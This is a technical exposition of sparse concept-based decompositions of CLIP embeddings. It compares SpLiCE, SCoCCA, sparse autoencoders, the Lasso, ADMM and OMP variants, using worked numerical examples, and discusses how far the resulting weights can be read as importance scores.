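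Arithmetic supports that conclusion, because subtracting the same vector from two embeddings leaves the difference between them unchanged, at least until they are rescaled. But after centring, the weights describe how a photograph differs from the average COCO photograph. A picture that is as posed as the average should need no weight on "posed", and a less posed one would need a negative weight, which SpLiCE forbids. "Closeup" and "posed" also describe a picture's content and style, so the mean reflects more than the modality.

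### Aligning the two modalities by correlation

Subtracting the mean from a set of embeddings shifts them all without changing how they are spread out. If images vary most along some directions and texts along others, centring does not remove that mismatch. *SCoCCA* (2026) addresses it with canonical correlation analysis, a statistical technique from 1936 that finds the directions along which two sets of paired measurements are most correlated.

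The input is a set of matching images and texts, with centred embeddings x and y. The technique looks for a direction u in the image space and a direction v in the text space such that the scores u · x and v · y rise and fall together as closely as possible. It then looks for another pair of directions whose scores are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and so on. One calculation gives all the pairs at once:

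Σ_X^(−1/2) Σ_XY Σ_Y^(−1/2) = Q_X S Q_Yᵀ

Σ_X and Σ_Y are the covariance matrices of the image and text embeddings, and Σ_XY is the covariance between them. Multiplying the image embeddings by Σ_X^(−1/2) and the text embeddings by Σ_Y^(−1/2) gives each set the same variance in every direction. The right-hand side is a singular value decomposition, and the diagonal of S contains the correlations in decreasing order. The image directions are the columns of U = Σ_X^(−1/2) Q_X, and the dictionary is C = Σ_X U.

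The dictionary has this form so that it can reconstruct the image embeddings. If U has as many columns as the embedding has coordinates, then x = C(Uᵀx) for every centred image embedding x, so using the scores Uᵀx as weights reproduces x exactly. The concept vectors therefore lie in the image space, and the sum contains no text vectors. The texts only influence which directions the dictionary contains.

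*SCoCCA* justifies this choice by its similarity to CLIP's training. One part of CLIP's loss pulls the embeddings of matching images and texts together, and another spreads the embeddings out. When embeddings are spread equally in every direction, the first part is proportional to the quantity that canonical correlation analysis maximises. The analysis therefore continues that part of CLIP's training without changing the encoders.

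The resulting vectors have no names. The experiments use 500 vectors, one for each of 500 ImageNet classes. To name them, the method computes the average image embedding of each class and assigns each vector a different class name, choosing the assignment that maximizes the total cosine similarity between the vectors and their class averages. This requires labelled images, which SpLiCE does not need, and it gives every vector a name even if the vector resembles no particular class.

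With a large version of CLIP, the average cosine similarity between the original and the reconstructed embedding is 0.99, compared with 0.58 for SpLiCE. Zero-shot accuracy is 0.74, compared with 0.48 for SpLiCE and 0.75 for CLIP itself. But much of the reconstruction quality comes from the size of the dictionary. With the smaller CLIP model, whose embeddings have 512 coordinates, the 500 vectors span almost the whole space and the similarity rises to 1.00. Given enough nonzero weights, such a dictionary could reproduce almost any vector, even a meaningless one.

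The method is most accurate when about half of its weights are zero, which leaves about 250 concepts per image, too many to read as an explanation. The ten largest contributions make up 30 per cent of the total in *SCoCCA*'s measure of concentration, compared with 89 per cent for SpLiCE.

The method is more convincing as a tool for editing. Setting the weight of an image's own class to zero lowered a classifier's probability for that class by 0.87 on average, while the same deletion in SpLiCE lowered it by 0.20. So the names carry information, at least for the classes they came from. Part of the difference comes from overlap in SpLiCE's dictionary, since related words can still represent a dog after the name of its breed is deleted. In a search of COCO for microwaves, the method returned images that clearly show one, while SpLiCE returned some pictures of whole kitchens. This is a single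 published example, but it suggests that the text vector for "microwave" also represents some of the surrounding kitchen.

### Positive and negative weights

CLIP-IP-OMP and *SCoCCA* allow negative weights, but SpLiCE does not. Chattopadhyay and colleagues take a negative weight to mean that the concept is absent from the image, because, they argue, CLIP's training pushes the dot product of an image with a matching text towards 1 and with a mismatched text towards −1. In their examples, the classifier's coefficients also tend to have the same sign as the weights, so negative weights seem to carry information about the class. Negative weights also make the reconstruction slightly more accurate, as expected, since they give the regression more freedom.

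The training argument is weaker than it sounds, because CLIP's loss only requires matching pairs to be more similar than mismatched ones. The average similarity between images and captions is close to 0, far from −1, so most absent concepts should get a weight near zero. Thousands of things are absent from a photograph of a tiger, and absence alone doesn't explain why "witch" gets a negative weight and "teapot" does not.

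The modality gap is another possible explanation for negative weights. In the simplified example above, fitting the uncentred embedding of the dog photograph with both "dog" and "witch" gives best weights of 0.61 for "dog" and −0.39 for "witch", although the photograph has no component in the witch direction. The negative weight improves the fit only by cancelling some of the shared text component that "dog" adds. After centring, the weight for "witch" is exactly zero. The published steps of CLIP-IP-OMP rescale the embeddings to length 1 but do not centre them, so some of its negative weights may arise this way.

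Bhalla and colleagues object to negative weights mainly because most concepts have no opposite. The opposite of "day" is "night", but "not a tiger" doesn't name anything. And even real opposites do not behave like negatives of each other in CLIP. If they did, their cosine similarity would be close to −1. Bhalla and colleagues measured it for 71 pairs of antonyms, and then compared every word in their dictionary with the same word after "not":

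| Pair | Before centring | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| Word and antonym | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| Word and "not" + word | 0.87 | 0.61 |

The vectors for "day" and "night" do not point in even roughly opposite directions, so a negative weight on "day" cannot replace a positive weight on "night". SpLiCE includes both words, and the regression determines which to use. Adding entries such as "not tiger" would not help either, because CLIP's text encoder places them close to "tiger". On average, a word's embedding is more similar to the embedding of its negation than a COCO photograph's embedding is to the embedding of its caption.

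In both rows, the drop from the first column to the second fits a shared component that contributes about 0.66 to every similarity before centring. If SpLiCE's threshold of 0.9 for near-duplicates applies to the uncentred vectors, it corresponds to roughly 0.7 after centring. The dictionary can then contain many pairs of closely related words, which makes it harder to trust the choice between the two words in a pair.

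Bhalla and colleagues also found that allowing negative weights made the selected words match human captions less well. This is weak evidence for ruling out negative weights, because captions rarely mention what a picture lacks. The missing opposites are a better argument, and they justify the restriction when people will read the weights. There is less reason for it when the weights only serve as input to a classifier, which can learn what a negative weight implies for each class.

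*SCoCCA* uses canonical correlation analysis, which doesn't determine which end of a direction is positive, because reversing u and v together leaves the correlation unchanged. The method names one end after a class, such as "beagle", and leaves the other unnamed. A negative weight on "beagle" therefore points towards something real in the image space that the explanation doesn't name.

### Learning the dictionary first

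Sparse autoencoders learn the vectors from data first, and researchers name the vectors afterwards. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) trained one on CLIP embeddings of the images in CC3M, a large collection of captioned web images. The network computes a long list of activations from each embedding, sets the negative ones to zero, and uses the rest as weights on the vectors in its own dictionary. Training minimises the squared length of the residual plus a penalty on the sum of the weights. It also adjusts the dictionary vectors so that they can reconstruct the embeddings with few nonzero weights.

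The names come from a list of the 20,000 most frequent English words. Each dictionary vector gets the word whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity to it. This step is less sensitive to the modality gap than a SpLiCE sum because a component that all words share changes every similarity by about the same amount, so the closest word remains the closest.

A word missing from the list is also less harmful here than in SpLiCE, where it changes the sum itself. The autoencoder of Rao and colleagues learned two separate vectors for bridges, and both got the name "bridge". When they added more specific phrases to the list, one became "arch bridge" and the other "suspension bridge". When they removed "bridge", the names changed to "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a famous arch bridge and a famous suspension bridge respectively. The vectors and their weights stayed the same in each case.

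The names still need checking. Rao and colleagues showed people the images that activate a concept most strongly and asked whether the images had something in common and whether the concept's name described it. The learned concepts did better on both questions than the individual coordinates of CLIP's embeddings. But the images had less in common when the concept's vector was far from its closest word, and some of these concepts made no sense to people. On scene photographs with labelled attributes, the named concepts had an overlap of 18.3 with the human labels, where 100 is perfect agreement. Searching for images directly with CLIP and the attribute words scored higher, at 22.0.

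A linear classifier using one of CLIP's smaller encoders reached 72.9 per cent accuracy on ImageNet with the learned concepts and 73.3 per cent with the raw embeddings. An earlier method that used concepts from GPT-3 reached 67.5 per cent. So the learned concepts preserve nearly all the information the task needs. But this isn't evidence that the concepts' names are right, because shuffling the names wouldn't change the classifier's predictions.

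### Concepts that only one modality uses

Another difficulty is that an autoencoder trained on images and captions together often learns a split dictionary, in which some vectors are active only for images and others only for text. A photograph of a dog and the caption "a dog" then have similar embeddings but share no selected concept. In *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026) ask whether this split is unavoidable.

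They prove that the geometry does not force a split. Suppose that the two embeddings in each of n pairs have a positive similarity, and that a split dictionary with p vectors reproduces all of them using at most K nonnegative weights each. Then there is a dictionary with p + n vectors that needs at most K + 1 weights per embedding and gives the two members of every pair at least one concept in common. The theorem doesn't guarantee a dictionary of practical size, though, because it allows one new vector for every pair, which means a million new vectors for a million pairs.

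To find a shared dictionary in practice, Kaushik and colleagues add a penalty to the training. If z_i and w_i are the weights of concept i for an image and for its caption, the penalty is the sum over all concepts of

√(z_i² + w_i²)

Suppose the image and the caption each use one concept with weight 1. The penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 if the concepts differ, but only √2 (about 1.41) if they are the same. Training therefore favours concepts that both modalities use. The network also learns separate offsets for images and texts, which play the same role as SpLiCE's two means. This training, combined with random masking of parts of the codes, produced more shared concepts and fewer vectors that are never active than a standard autoencoder did.

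### Learned concepts against labelled ones

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) examines whether learned concepts resemble the ones people would choose. It compares sparse autoencoders, which learn their concepts, with concept bottleneck models, which first predict a fixed set of human-labelled concepts and then derive the class from those predictions. Both kinds of model apply nonnegative weights to a dictionary of concept vectors, so the possible sums form a cone, and one can measure how well the learned dictionary's cone covers the labelled concepts. The labelled vectors come from supervised training rather than a text encoder, so the results apply to SpLiCE only by analogy.

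Rocchi and colleagues use several measures, all with a maximum of 1. Coverage is the share of the labelled vectors that sparse sums of learned vectors can reproduce. Predictability (R²) measures how well a linear formula can compute the activations of the labelled concepts from those of all the learned concepts. Overlap compares the 20 most active concepts of each kind for the same image. Alignment is the average correlation between a learned concept and its closest labelled counterpart. As a check, they applied the measures to an untrained autoencoder with random vectors. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, an image network, on bird photographs (CUB) and ImageNet.

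| Measure | CUB, trained | CUB, random | ImageNet, trained | ImageNet, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.87 |
| Predictability | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Overlap | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Alignment | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The trained autoencoders contain most of the information in the labelled concepts, but they rarely have a single vector for any one concept. For example, "red wing" would be spread over many learned concepts, so a reader of the sparse code could not recover it, although a formula could. On the bird photographs, being able to predict the labelled concepts is weak evidence that the vectors capture them, because even random vectors reach 0.85.

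In the coverage figures, random vectors cover the labelled concepts much better than trained ones do, because they point in all directions. A large dictionary's ability to reproduce a vector is therefore no evidence that its entries mean anything. This applies to SpLiCE's 15,000 text vectors too, although their names do not depend on the fit.

Changing the autoencoder's settings improves some measures and worsens others. Allowing more nonzero weights raised coverage and predictability but made individual vectors less similar to labelled ones. Larger dictionaries had much the same effect, and Rocchi and colleagues found the best balance with about twice as many vectors as the embedding has coordinates. They also note that small changes in the settings or the random starting point can produce very different dictionaries with similar reconstruction errors, so two researchers who train autoencoders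 on the same images may end up with different concepts. If they instead use SpLiCE's vocabulary with the same CLIP model, they start from identical concept vectors, and only the regression can make their explanations differ.

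## How the regression picks a few concepts

For each photograph, the regression chooses a few vectors from the dictionary and sets their weights. The ideal version is too slow to solve, so researchers use either the Lasso or orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) instead.

### The fewest concepts that come close enough

Bhalla and colleagues start from the following problem. Among all codes w without negative weights that satisfy

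cos(z, Cw) ≥ 1 − ε

find one with the fewest nonzero weights. Here z and the columns of C are already centred and rescaled to length 1, and ε is the error that the user will tolerate. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the cosine. With the best choice of that number, a cosine of at least 0.9 is the same requirement as a residual no longer than 0.44.

A small invented example will serve for the whole section:

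- z = (0.8, 0, 0.6)
- dog = (1, 0, 0)
- puppy = (0.9, 0.436, 0)
- beach = (0, 0, 1)

The vectors for "dog" and "puppy" have a cosine similarity of 0.9, and both are at right angles to "beach". With only three concepts, we can try every set. The best single concept is "dog", which has a cosine of 0.80 with z. Adding "puppy" to it doesn't help. "Puppy" and "beach" together reach 0.94, while "dog" and "beach" reproduce z exactly with weights of 0.8 and 0.6. If the required cosine is 0.95, the answer is "dog" and "beach". If it is 0.9, "puppy" and "beach" is an equally good answer, because the only goal is to reach the required cosine with as few concepts as possible.

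Trying every set of concepts would take too long with a real dictionary. There are about 1.6 × 10³⁵ ways to choose ten concepts from 15,000, and a computer that tested a billion sets per second would need 5 × 10¹⁸ years. A better search method might avoid most of this work for some images, but probably not for every possible input, because the problem is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly. *The Geometry and Well-Posedness of Sparse Regularized Linear Regression* (2024) defines a problem as NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it could be turned into a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. "Fast" means that the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the input. Nobody knows whether fast algorithms for NP-hard problems exist.

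Natarajan (1995), in *Sparse approximate solutions to linear systems*, showed that finding the sparsest sum is NP-hard when weights can have either sign. Nguyen, Soussen and colleagues (2019), in *NP-hardness of ℓ₀ minimization problems*, extended the result to nonnegative weights. The proof uses a puzzle called exact cover by 3-sets, in which one is given m objects and a list of triples of them, and must decide whether some of the triples together contain every object exactly once. In the regression version, the target is a list of m ones, and each triple becomes a vector with ones in the positions of its three objects and zeros elsewhere. Each vector has only three nonzero entries, so reproducing the target takes at least m/3 vectors, and m/3 are enough only if no two of the chosen triples overlap. Anyone who could find the sparsest sum could therefore solve the puzzle. The weights in a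 solution with m/3 vectors all equal 1, so the proof still works when negative weights are forbidden.

Finding a near-optimal answer is also hard. Nguyen, Soussen and colleagues cite a proof that, when weights can be positive or negative, it is NP-hard even to get within a factor of roughly ln n of the smallest number of concepts, where n is the size of the dictionary (ln n is 9.6 for 15,000 concepts). But all of these results concern the worst case, and the dictionaries in the proofs look nothing like text embeddings. A fast method could still work in most cases, although the results rule out one that always works.

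### Ranking by similarity

The fastest shortcut is to compute the cosine similarity of every concept with the image embedding and keep the highest few. In the example, the similarities are 0.80 for "dog", 0.72 for "puppy" and 0.60 for "beach". The top two are therefore "dog" and "puppy", which leaves out "beach". The best weighted sum of "dog" and "puppy" gives "puppy" a weight of zero and leaves a residual of length 0.6, which is the entire beach component of the image embedding.

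Ranking concepts by their similarity to the image embedding fails in a large vocabulary because many concept vectors point in similar directions. For a photograph of a large dog on a beach, "dog" and its near-synonyms can fill the list before "beach" appears. The ranking would work if all the concept vectors were at right angles to one another. The best weight for each concept would then be its own similarity to the image embedding, whatever else was in the sum, so the most similar concepts would also give the best fit.

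### The Lasso

Bhalla and colleagues make two changes to the exact problem. They replace the number of nonzero weights with the sum of the weights, and they stop rescaling Cw to length 1 before comparing it with z. The task is now to minimise

‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ(w₁ + … + w_m), with every w_j ≥ 0

This is the Lasso with nonnegative weights. The number λ controls how strongly weights are penalized, and the factor 2 only simplifies later formulas. The new problem is convex, so a code that no small change can improve is the best code overall. The exact problem lacks this property because any nonzero weight, however small, adds a full 1 to the count.

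Minimising the sum of the weights often minimises the number of concepts too, but not always. *Equivalence and Strong Equivalence between Sparsest and Least ℓ₁-Norm Nonnegative Solutions* (2013) reports that minimising the sum finds the sparsest nonnegative solution in many cases that the known guarantees don't cover. That paper is about weighted sums that match their target exactly, whereas SpLiCE's weighted sum of concepts always leaves a residual.

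To see which concepts the Lasso selects, write r = z − Cw for the residual and change a single weight w_j by a small amount δ. The residual becomes r − δc_j. Because c_j has length 1, the total changes by

−2δ(c_j · r − λ) + δ²

When δ is small enough, the first term outweighs the second. If c_j · r is greater than λ, raising w_j lowers the total. If c_j · r is less than λ, lowering w_j lowers the total, but this is only allowed if w_j is above zero. At the minimum no such improvement remains, which gives the optimality rule:

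- c_j · r = λ for every selected concept
- c_j · r ≤ λ for every other concept

Convexity makes the converse true as well, so any code that satisfies both lines is a solution.

The rule explains why most weights are exactly zero, not just small. The regression adjusts a selected concept's weight until the concept's dot product with the residual equals λ. An unselected concept can have any dot product up to λ, so slight changes in the image leave its weight at zero. With only one concept c in the dictionary, the solution is w = max(0, c · z − λ), which is zero for every similarity up to λ. A penalty of λw², which statisticians also use to keep weights small, gives w = (c · z)/(1 + λ) instead, which is positive for any positive similarity. With a whole vocabulary, the squared penalty would give small positive weights to a great many words.

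In the example with λ = 0.2, the Lasso gives "dog" a weight of 0.6, "beach" 0.4 and "puppy" 0. To check this, subtract the sum from z, which leaves r = (0.2, 0, 0.2). The dot product of r with "dog" is 0.2 and with "beach" 0.2, as the rule requires, and with "puppy" it is 0.18, just below the threshold. Raising λ removes concepts one at a time:

| λ | dog | puppy | beach | Length of residual | Cosine of the sum with z |
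|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.998 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.984 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.800 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | – |

At λ = 0.6 only "dog" remains. "Puppy" never enters, even though it is more similar to the image than "beach" is. Writing out the dot product with the residual shows why:

c_j · r = c_j · z − [w₁(c_j · c₁) + … + w_m(c_j · c_m)]

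The first term is the concept's similarity to the image, which is all a ranking uses. The bracket is the concept's overlap with the weighted sum. For "puppy" at λ = 0.2, the similarity is 0.72 and the overlap with "dog" is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, which leaves 0.18. "Beach" has no overlap with "dog", so nothing is subtracted from its similarity. The Lasso selects a concept for what it adds to the others, not just for how well it matches the image.

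A weight of zero therefore doesn't mean that the concept is absent from the picture. "Puppy" has zero weight here because "dog" is also in the dictionary. If we delete "dog", the weight of "puppy" for the same photograph rises from 0 to 0.52.

The overlap can also be negative, which makes a concept more likely to be picked. In the earlier example with the kitchen and the bicycle, the Lasso at λ = 0.2 gives "dog" a weight of 0.6 and "beach" 0.28. The dot products of "kitchen" and "bicycle" with the residual are then 0.06 and 0.17, so both stay out. At λ = 0.15 "bicycle" gets in, even though its similarity to the image is −0.19. A low penalty lets in words that only reduce the error left by better ones.

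Bhalla and colleagues use a penalty λ of around 0.2 to 0.3 for most datasets, chosen to give 5 to 20 concepts per image. The dot product of two random directions in 512 dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 0.04, so at λ = 0.2 a word unrelated to the remaining content of an image would rarely reach the threshold by chance, though text embeddings are less evenly spread than random vectors. Because the user sets the penalty rather than the number of concepts, the number varies between images. Their six example photographs have between 7 and 20 concepts each.

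In the table, the weighted sum at λ = 0.4 without rescaling is too short but points in almost the right direction, so the residual is long even though the cosine is still 0.984. SpLiCE rescales the sum after solving, which corrects its length but not the proportions of the weights. The ratio of "dog" to "beach" is 4 to 3 in z but 2 to 1 at λ = 0.4. This distortion matters when people read the weights as importance scores.

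### Solving the Lasso for many images

For their experiments, Bhalla and colleagues use the Lasso solver in scikit-learn, a standard software library. They also wrote a solver for large collections that processes a batch of images at once on a graphics processor. This second solver uses the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits a difficult problem into two easy ones and forces their solutions to agree.

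The difficulty in the Lasso is that the squared residual ties all the weights together, while the penalty and the ban on negative weights act on each weight separately. ADMM keeps two copies of the code. One copy, w, has to fit the image, and the other, v, has to be sparse and nonnegative. A third list, u, records how far the copies have disagreed so far. The method works with the quantity

‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ(v₁ + … + v_m) + (ρ/2)‖w − v + u‖²

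where ρ is a positive number that sets the cost of disagreement. Each round has three steps.

1. Minimise over w, with v and u fixed. Setting the gradient to zero gives 2Cᵀ(Cw − z) + ρ(w − v + u) = 0, so w = (2CᵀC + ρI)⁻¹(2Cᵀz + ρ(v − u)).
2. Minimise over v, with w and u fixed. Each coordinate is now a separate problem, with the solution v_j = max(0, w_j + u_j − 2λ/ρ).
3. Add the remaining disagreement, w − v, to u.

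The second step creates the zeros by lowering every weight by the same amount and setting any that would become negative to zero. The first step uses the inverse of a matrix with 15,000 rows and columns. This matrix is the same for every image and every round, so the solver inverts it only once, and a standard identity reduces that to inverting a 512-by-512 matrix.

These formulas differ in two places from the ones in the appendix by Bhalla and colleagues, which appear to contain slips. The printed first step has 2Cw where 2Cᵀz belongs, and the printed second step subtracts λ/ρ instead of 2λ/ρ. One can check the threshold in the second step against the optimality rule. Once the copies agree and nothing changes, the first step gives c_j · r = ρu_j/2. For a selected concept, the second step gives u_j = 2λ/ρ, so c_j · r = λ, as the optimality rule requires. With the printed threshold, c_j ·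 r would be λ/2, so a reader who programmed it would solve the Lasso with half the intended penalty and would tend to get longer explanations.

In the example, with λ = 0.2, ρ = 5 and everything starting at zero, the first round gives v the values 0.11 for "dog", 0.08 for "puppy" and 0.09 for "beach", so the method has selected all three at this point. Because "dog" and "puppy" account for some of the same content in the image, fitting the image over many further rounds moves the weights toward 0.6 for "dog", 0 for "puppy" and 0.4 for "beach".

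Bhalla and colleagues also set ρ to 5, which affects the speed but not the solution. They stop when the distance between the two copies and ρ times the change in v since the last round are both below 0.0001. A batch of 1,024 images meets both conditions in fewer than 1,000 rounds. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, zero-shot accuracy and reconstruction were about the same as with the scikit-learn solver, as expected, since both methods solve the same convex problem.

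### One concept at a time

OMP stays closer to the exact problem, in that it counts concepts and doesn't penalise the size of their weights. It avoids the impossible search by never looking more than one concept ahead. Nguyen and colleagues, who arrange their dictionary as a tree, set out the standard version as follows:

1. Start with no concepts, so that the residual r is the image embedding itself.
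2. Compute the dot product of every concept vector with r, and add the concept with the largest absolute value to the selected set.
3. Refit the weights of all the selected concepts together by ordinary least squares.
4. Subtract the new weighted sum from z to get the new residual.
5. Return to the second step, unless the residual is short enough or the set has reached its maximum size.

In the example, the first pass selects "dog" because it has the largest dot product with the image, 0.8. The best weight for it is 0.8, which leaves a residual of (0, 0, 0.6). "Puppy" now has a dot product of 0 with the residual, because it overlapped with the image only along "dog". "Beach" still has a dot product of 0.6, so the second pass selects it. The refit gives weights of 0.8 and 0.6, and the residual is then zero. The Lasso at λ = 0.2 selects the same two concepts, but each of its weights is smaller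 by 0.2.

That difference comes from the refit. Least squares without a penalty leaves a residual whose dot product with every selected vector is 0, whereas the Lasso leaves it at λ. The zero dot product also keeps OMP from choosing the same concept twice. If the selected vectors aren't orthogonal, the refit also changes the weights from earlier passes, so a concept's final weight may be very different from the one it first received.

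OMP lets the user set the number of concepts in an explanation. This is convenient for comparing images, but a number set too high adds concepts the sum doesn't need. In the example with the kitchen and the bicycle, OMP selects "dog" and then "beach", and would add "bicycle" on a third pass if it weren't set to stop after two.

Because the second step uses the absolute value, standard OMP can select a concept that points away from the residual and give it a negative weight. This is how "witch" entered the explanation of the tiger photograph. *An optimized version of non-negative OMP* (Nguyen, Soussen and colleagues, 2017) describes the variant without negative weights. This variant has to select the concept with the largest positive dot product, and its refit has to keep every weight at zero or above, which takes more computation than ordinary least squares.

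A greedy method can't take back a choice. If the first concept is wrong, the later passes can shrink its weight, but they still have to build the rest of the sum around it. Nguyen and colleagues reduce this risk with a beam search, which carries several partial explanations forward at once. Their dictionary contains the differences between each category and its parent in the tree, so that the vector for a cat is the sum

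animal + (mammal − animal) + (cat − mammal)

With the category vectors in the dictionary, the shortest explanation of a cat image would be the single word "cat", which doesn't tell the reader why. At each step, the method can only move from a category to one of its children, which on ImageNet means choosing among at most 25 candidates at a time, over 14 levels. It extends each of the B best partial paths, refits the weights, and keeps the B paths with the smallest residuals. A path that begins with "object" can therefore lose to one that begins with "animal", even if it fit better at first. On ImageNet, raising B from 1 to 32 increased the share of selected concepts that were correct, and running time rose only modestly because a graphics processor can extend the paths in parallel. The improvement depends on having a tree, so it doesn't extend to a flat list of caption words, which has no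 parents and children to guide the search.

### Normalising the score

CLIP-IP-OMP, the classifier of Chattopadhyay and colleagues, uses a variant of OMP called IP-OMP. IP stands for information pursuit, a method that Geman and Jedynak introduced in 1996 for tracking roads in satellite images. As in the game of twenty questions, the method chooses each question based on the answers so far. It picks the question whose answer has the highest mutual information with the unknown, meaning the one that reduces uncertainty about the unknown the most on average.

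An image embedding is a fixed list of numbers, so applying information pursuit to a weighted sum requires adding a source of uncertainty. Chattopadhyay and colleagues introduce a random vector g whose coordinates are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The unknown is the number z · g, and the question for concept j has the answer c_j · g. Since g can point in any direction, the answers for a few concepts predict z · g reliably only if a weighted sum of those concepts comes close to z. If the embedding were instead treated as a random draw from all possible images, the most informative first question would be the same for every photograph, because information pursuit chooses it before seeing any answer.

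The mutual information is easy to compute for normal variables, because their uncertainty depends only on their variance. The variance of c_j · g is 1. For someone who knows z · g, it falls to 1 − cos²(c_j, z). The mutual information is half the logarithm of the ratio between the two:

−½ ln(1 − cos²(c_j, z))

This grows with a concept's absolute cosine similarity to the image, so the best first question is about the concept with the highest absolute similarity. In the example, the similarities are 0.51 for "dog", 0.37 for "puppy" and 0.22 for "beach".

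After some questions, the answers have fixed the component of g that lies in the span of the selected vectors. Only the parts of z and c_j at right angles to that span are still uncertain. For z, this part is the residual r. For c_j, call it c_j⊥. The same calculation with these parts in place of the originals leads to the score

|c_j · r| / (‖c_j⊥‖ ‖r‖)

The numerator is OMP's score, and ‖r‖ is the same for every concept. IP-OMP therefore differs from OMP only in dividing by ‖c_j⊥‖, the length of the part of the concept vector that the selected concepts can't reproduce. The random vector g no longer appears in the formula, so the procedure gives the same selection every time.

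The score also has a simpler meaning. If IP-OMP adds concept j and refits all the weights, the squared length of the new residual is

‖r‖² − (c_j · r)² / ‖c_j⊥‖² = ‖r‖²(1 − score²)

The concept with the highest score is the one that leaves the shortest residual after refitting. This selection rule is called orthogonal least squares, and several researchers have rediscovered it under different names. Zhou and colleagues used the same rule, restricted to positive weights, to decompose classes. The derivation of IP-OMP from information pursuit therefore arrives at an existing algorithm. The questions in that derivation are about projections onto a random direction, not about whether the picture contains a dog. They also don't concern the class that the classifier has to predict, so IP-OMP selects concepts that reconstruct the embedding rather than concepts that predict the class. Chattopadhyay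 and colleagues list this as a limitation, since they have to train a separate classifier on the weights.

The normalisation matters when concepts overlap. For example, a photograph in which the beach is barely visible and the dog is somewhat puppy-like might have z = (0.97, 0.20, 0.14). Both methods select "dog" first, which leaves r = (0, 0.20, 0.14). The dot products with r are 0.09 for "puppy" and 0.14 for "beach", so OMP selects "beach" next. But "dog" already accounts for most of the "puppy" vector, so ‖c_j⊥‖ for "puppy" is only 0.436. Dividing by it raises the figure for "puppy" to 0.20, so IP-OMP selects "puppy". The refit then cuts the weight of "dog" from 0.97 to 0.56 and gives "puppy" 0.46. The residual is shorter than with OMP, 0.14 instead of 0.20, but the explanation names the animal twice and leaves out the beach, so a better fit may not give a more useful explanation when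 the vocabulary has many near-synonyms.

In simulations by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, the methods recovered the exact code almost equally often over 1,000 trials per setting, and their average errors were nearly equal when the signals contained noise. Each signal combined a few vectors chosen at random from a random dictionary of 256 or 1,024 vectors. The formula predicts similar results for random vectors because the selected concepts account for a similar share of every remaining vector, so dividing by ‖c_j⊥‖ hardly changes the order. This prediction does not carry over to text embeddings of related words. Chattopadhyay and colleagues mention earlier reports that the normalised version recovers the right code more often when the dictionary vectors are strongly correlated.

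IP-OMP took about 40 hours on one graphics card to compute codes with 50 concepts for the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet, or roughly a ninth of a second per image. Codes with 10 concepts took about 6 hours. Most of the time goes into recomputing the projections onto the selected vectors, so longer explanations take more time. On the same card, training a label-free concept bottleneck model, which scores each image against every concept, took about 50 hours for one choice of settings. Variational information pursuit, which trains a neural network to choose the questions, took about four days. These figures measure somewhat different things, because the times for the other two methods are for training, while IP-OMP needs no training to select concepts but has to run its search again for every new image.

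## What the weights measure as importance scores

A concept's weight measures how much it contributes to rebuilding the image embedding. The weight is only indirect evidence of how certain it is that the concept is in the picture, or how much the concept influences the class that a classifier predicts. These three quantities can rank the same two concepts in different orders. A reader who sees "dog 0.6, beach 0.4" will probably conclude that the dog is more important than the beach, but the weights directly show only that it contributes more to rebuilding the embedding.

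### Rebuilding the embedding

Every concept vector has length 1, so the term w_jc_j in the sum has length w_j. To see how much the fit depends on a concept, delete it and leave the other weights as they are. The residual changes from r to r + w_jc_j, and its squared length grows by

w_j² + 2w_j(c_j · r)

At the Lasso solution, c_j · r equals λ for every selected concept, so deleting a concept raises the squared residual by w_j² + 2λw_j, and a larger weight means a larger loss of fit. With orthogonal matching pursuit, c_j · r is 0, so the increase is w_j² whether the weight is positive or negative. In the running example with z = (0.8, 0, 0.6) and λ = 0.2, the Lasso weights are 0.6 for "dog" and 0.4 for "beach", and the squared residual is 0.08. Deleting "dog" raises it to 0.68, while deleting "beach" raises it to 0.40.

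This result depends on the other weights staying fixed. If the regression refits them after a concept is deleted, similar concepts replace part of its contribution. In the earlier example with the barely visible beach, IP-OMP gave "puppy" a weight of 0.46. Deleting "puppy" adds 0.21 to the squared residual without refitting, but only 0.04 with refitting, because "dog" replaces most of its contribution.

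### Presence in the picture

The best theoretical reason to treat a weight as a sign that a concept is present is that, under the five premises behind SpLiCE, the true weights are the strengths of the concepts in the scene. Bhalla and colleagues also found some empirical support using Stanford Cars, a dataset of photographs of cars from 1991 to 2012 labelled by make and year. They decomposed the photographs and, for each year, compared the share of the total weight on "convertible" and "yellow" with the actual percentage of convertibles and yellow cars. The shares generally matched the percentages, and the weights reflected a rise in brightly coloured sports cars in the early 2000s.

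That comparison follows one concept across many photographs, so errors on individual pictures can cancel out, which can't happen in a single explanation. In the tiger example of Chattopadhyay and colleagues, "a Savannah" gets a positive weight although the photograph doesn't show one. They suspect that CLIP associates the two because tigers are found in savannahs, so the weight may reflect something that often appears with tigers but isn't in this picture.

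An explanation can also omit concepts that are present in the image. Bhalla and colleagues found that nouns dominate the selected concepts across several datasets, while verbs and adjectives appear less often and with smaller weights. They suggest that a noun can already include relevant adjectives and other concepts, as "lemon" includes "yellow" and "fruit". The explanation of a photograph of a yellow lemon might therefore give "yellow" no weight.

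A concept's weight measures how strongly it contributes to the embedding, not how certain it is that the concept appears in the image. A small dog in the corner of a beach photograph may be unmistakable but probably contributes little to the embedding. A weight of 0.4 for "dog" does not mean there is a 40 per cent chance that the photograph contains a dog. To estimate that probability, we would need to count how often dogs appear in labelled photographs where the weight is near 0.4.

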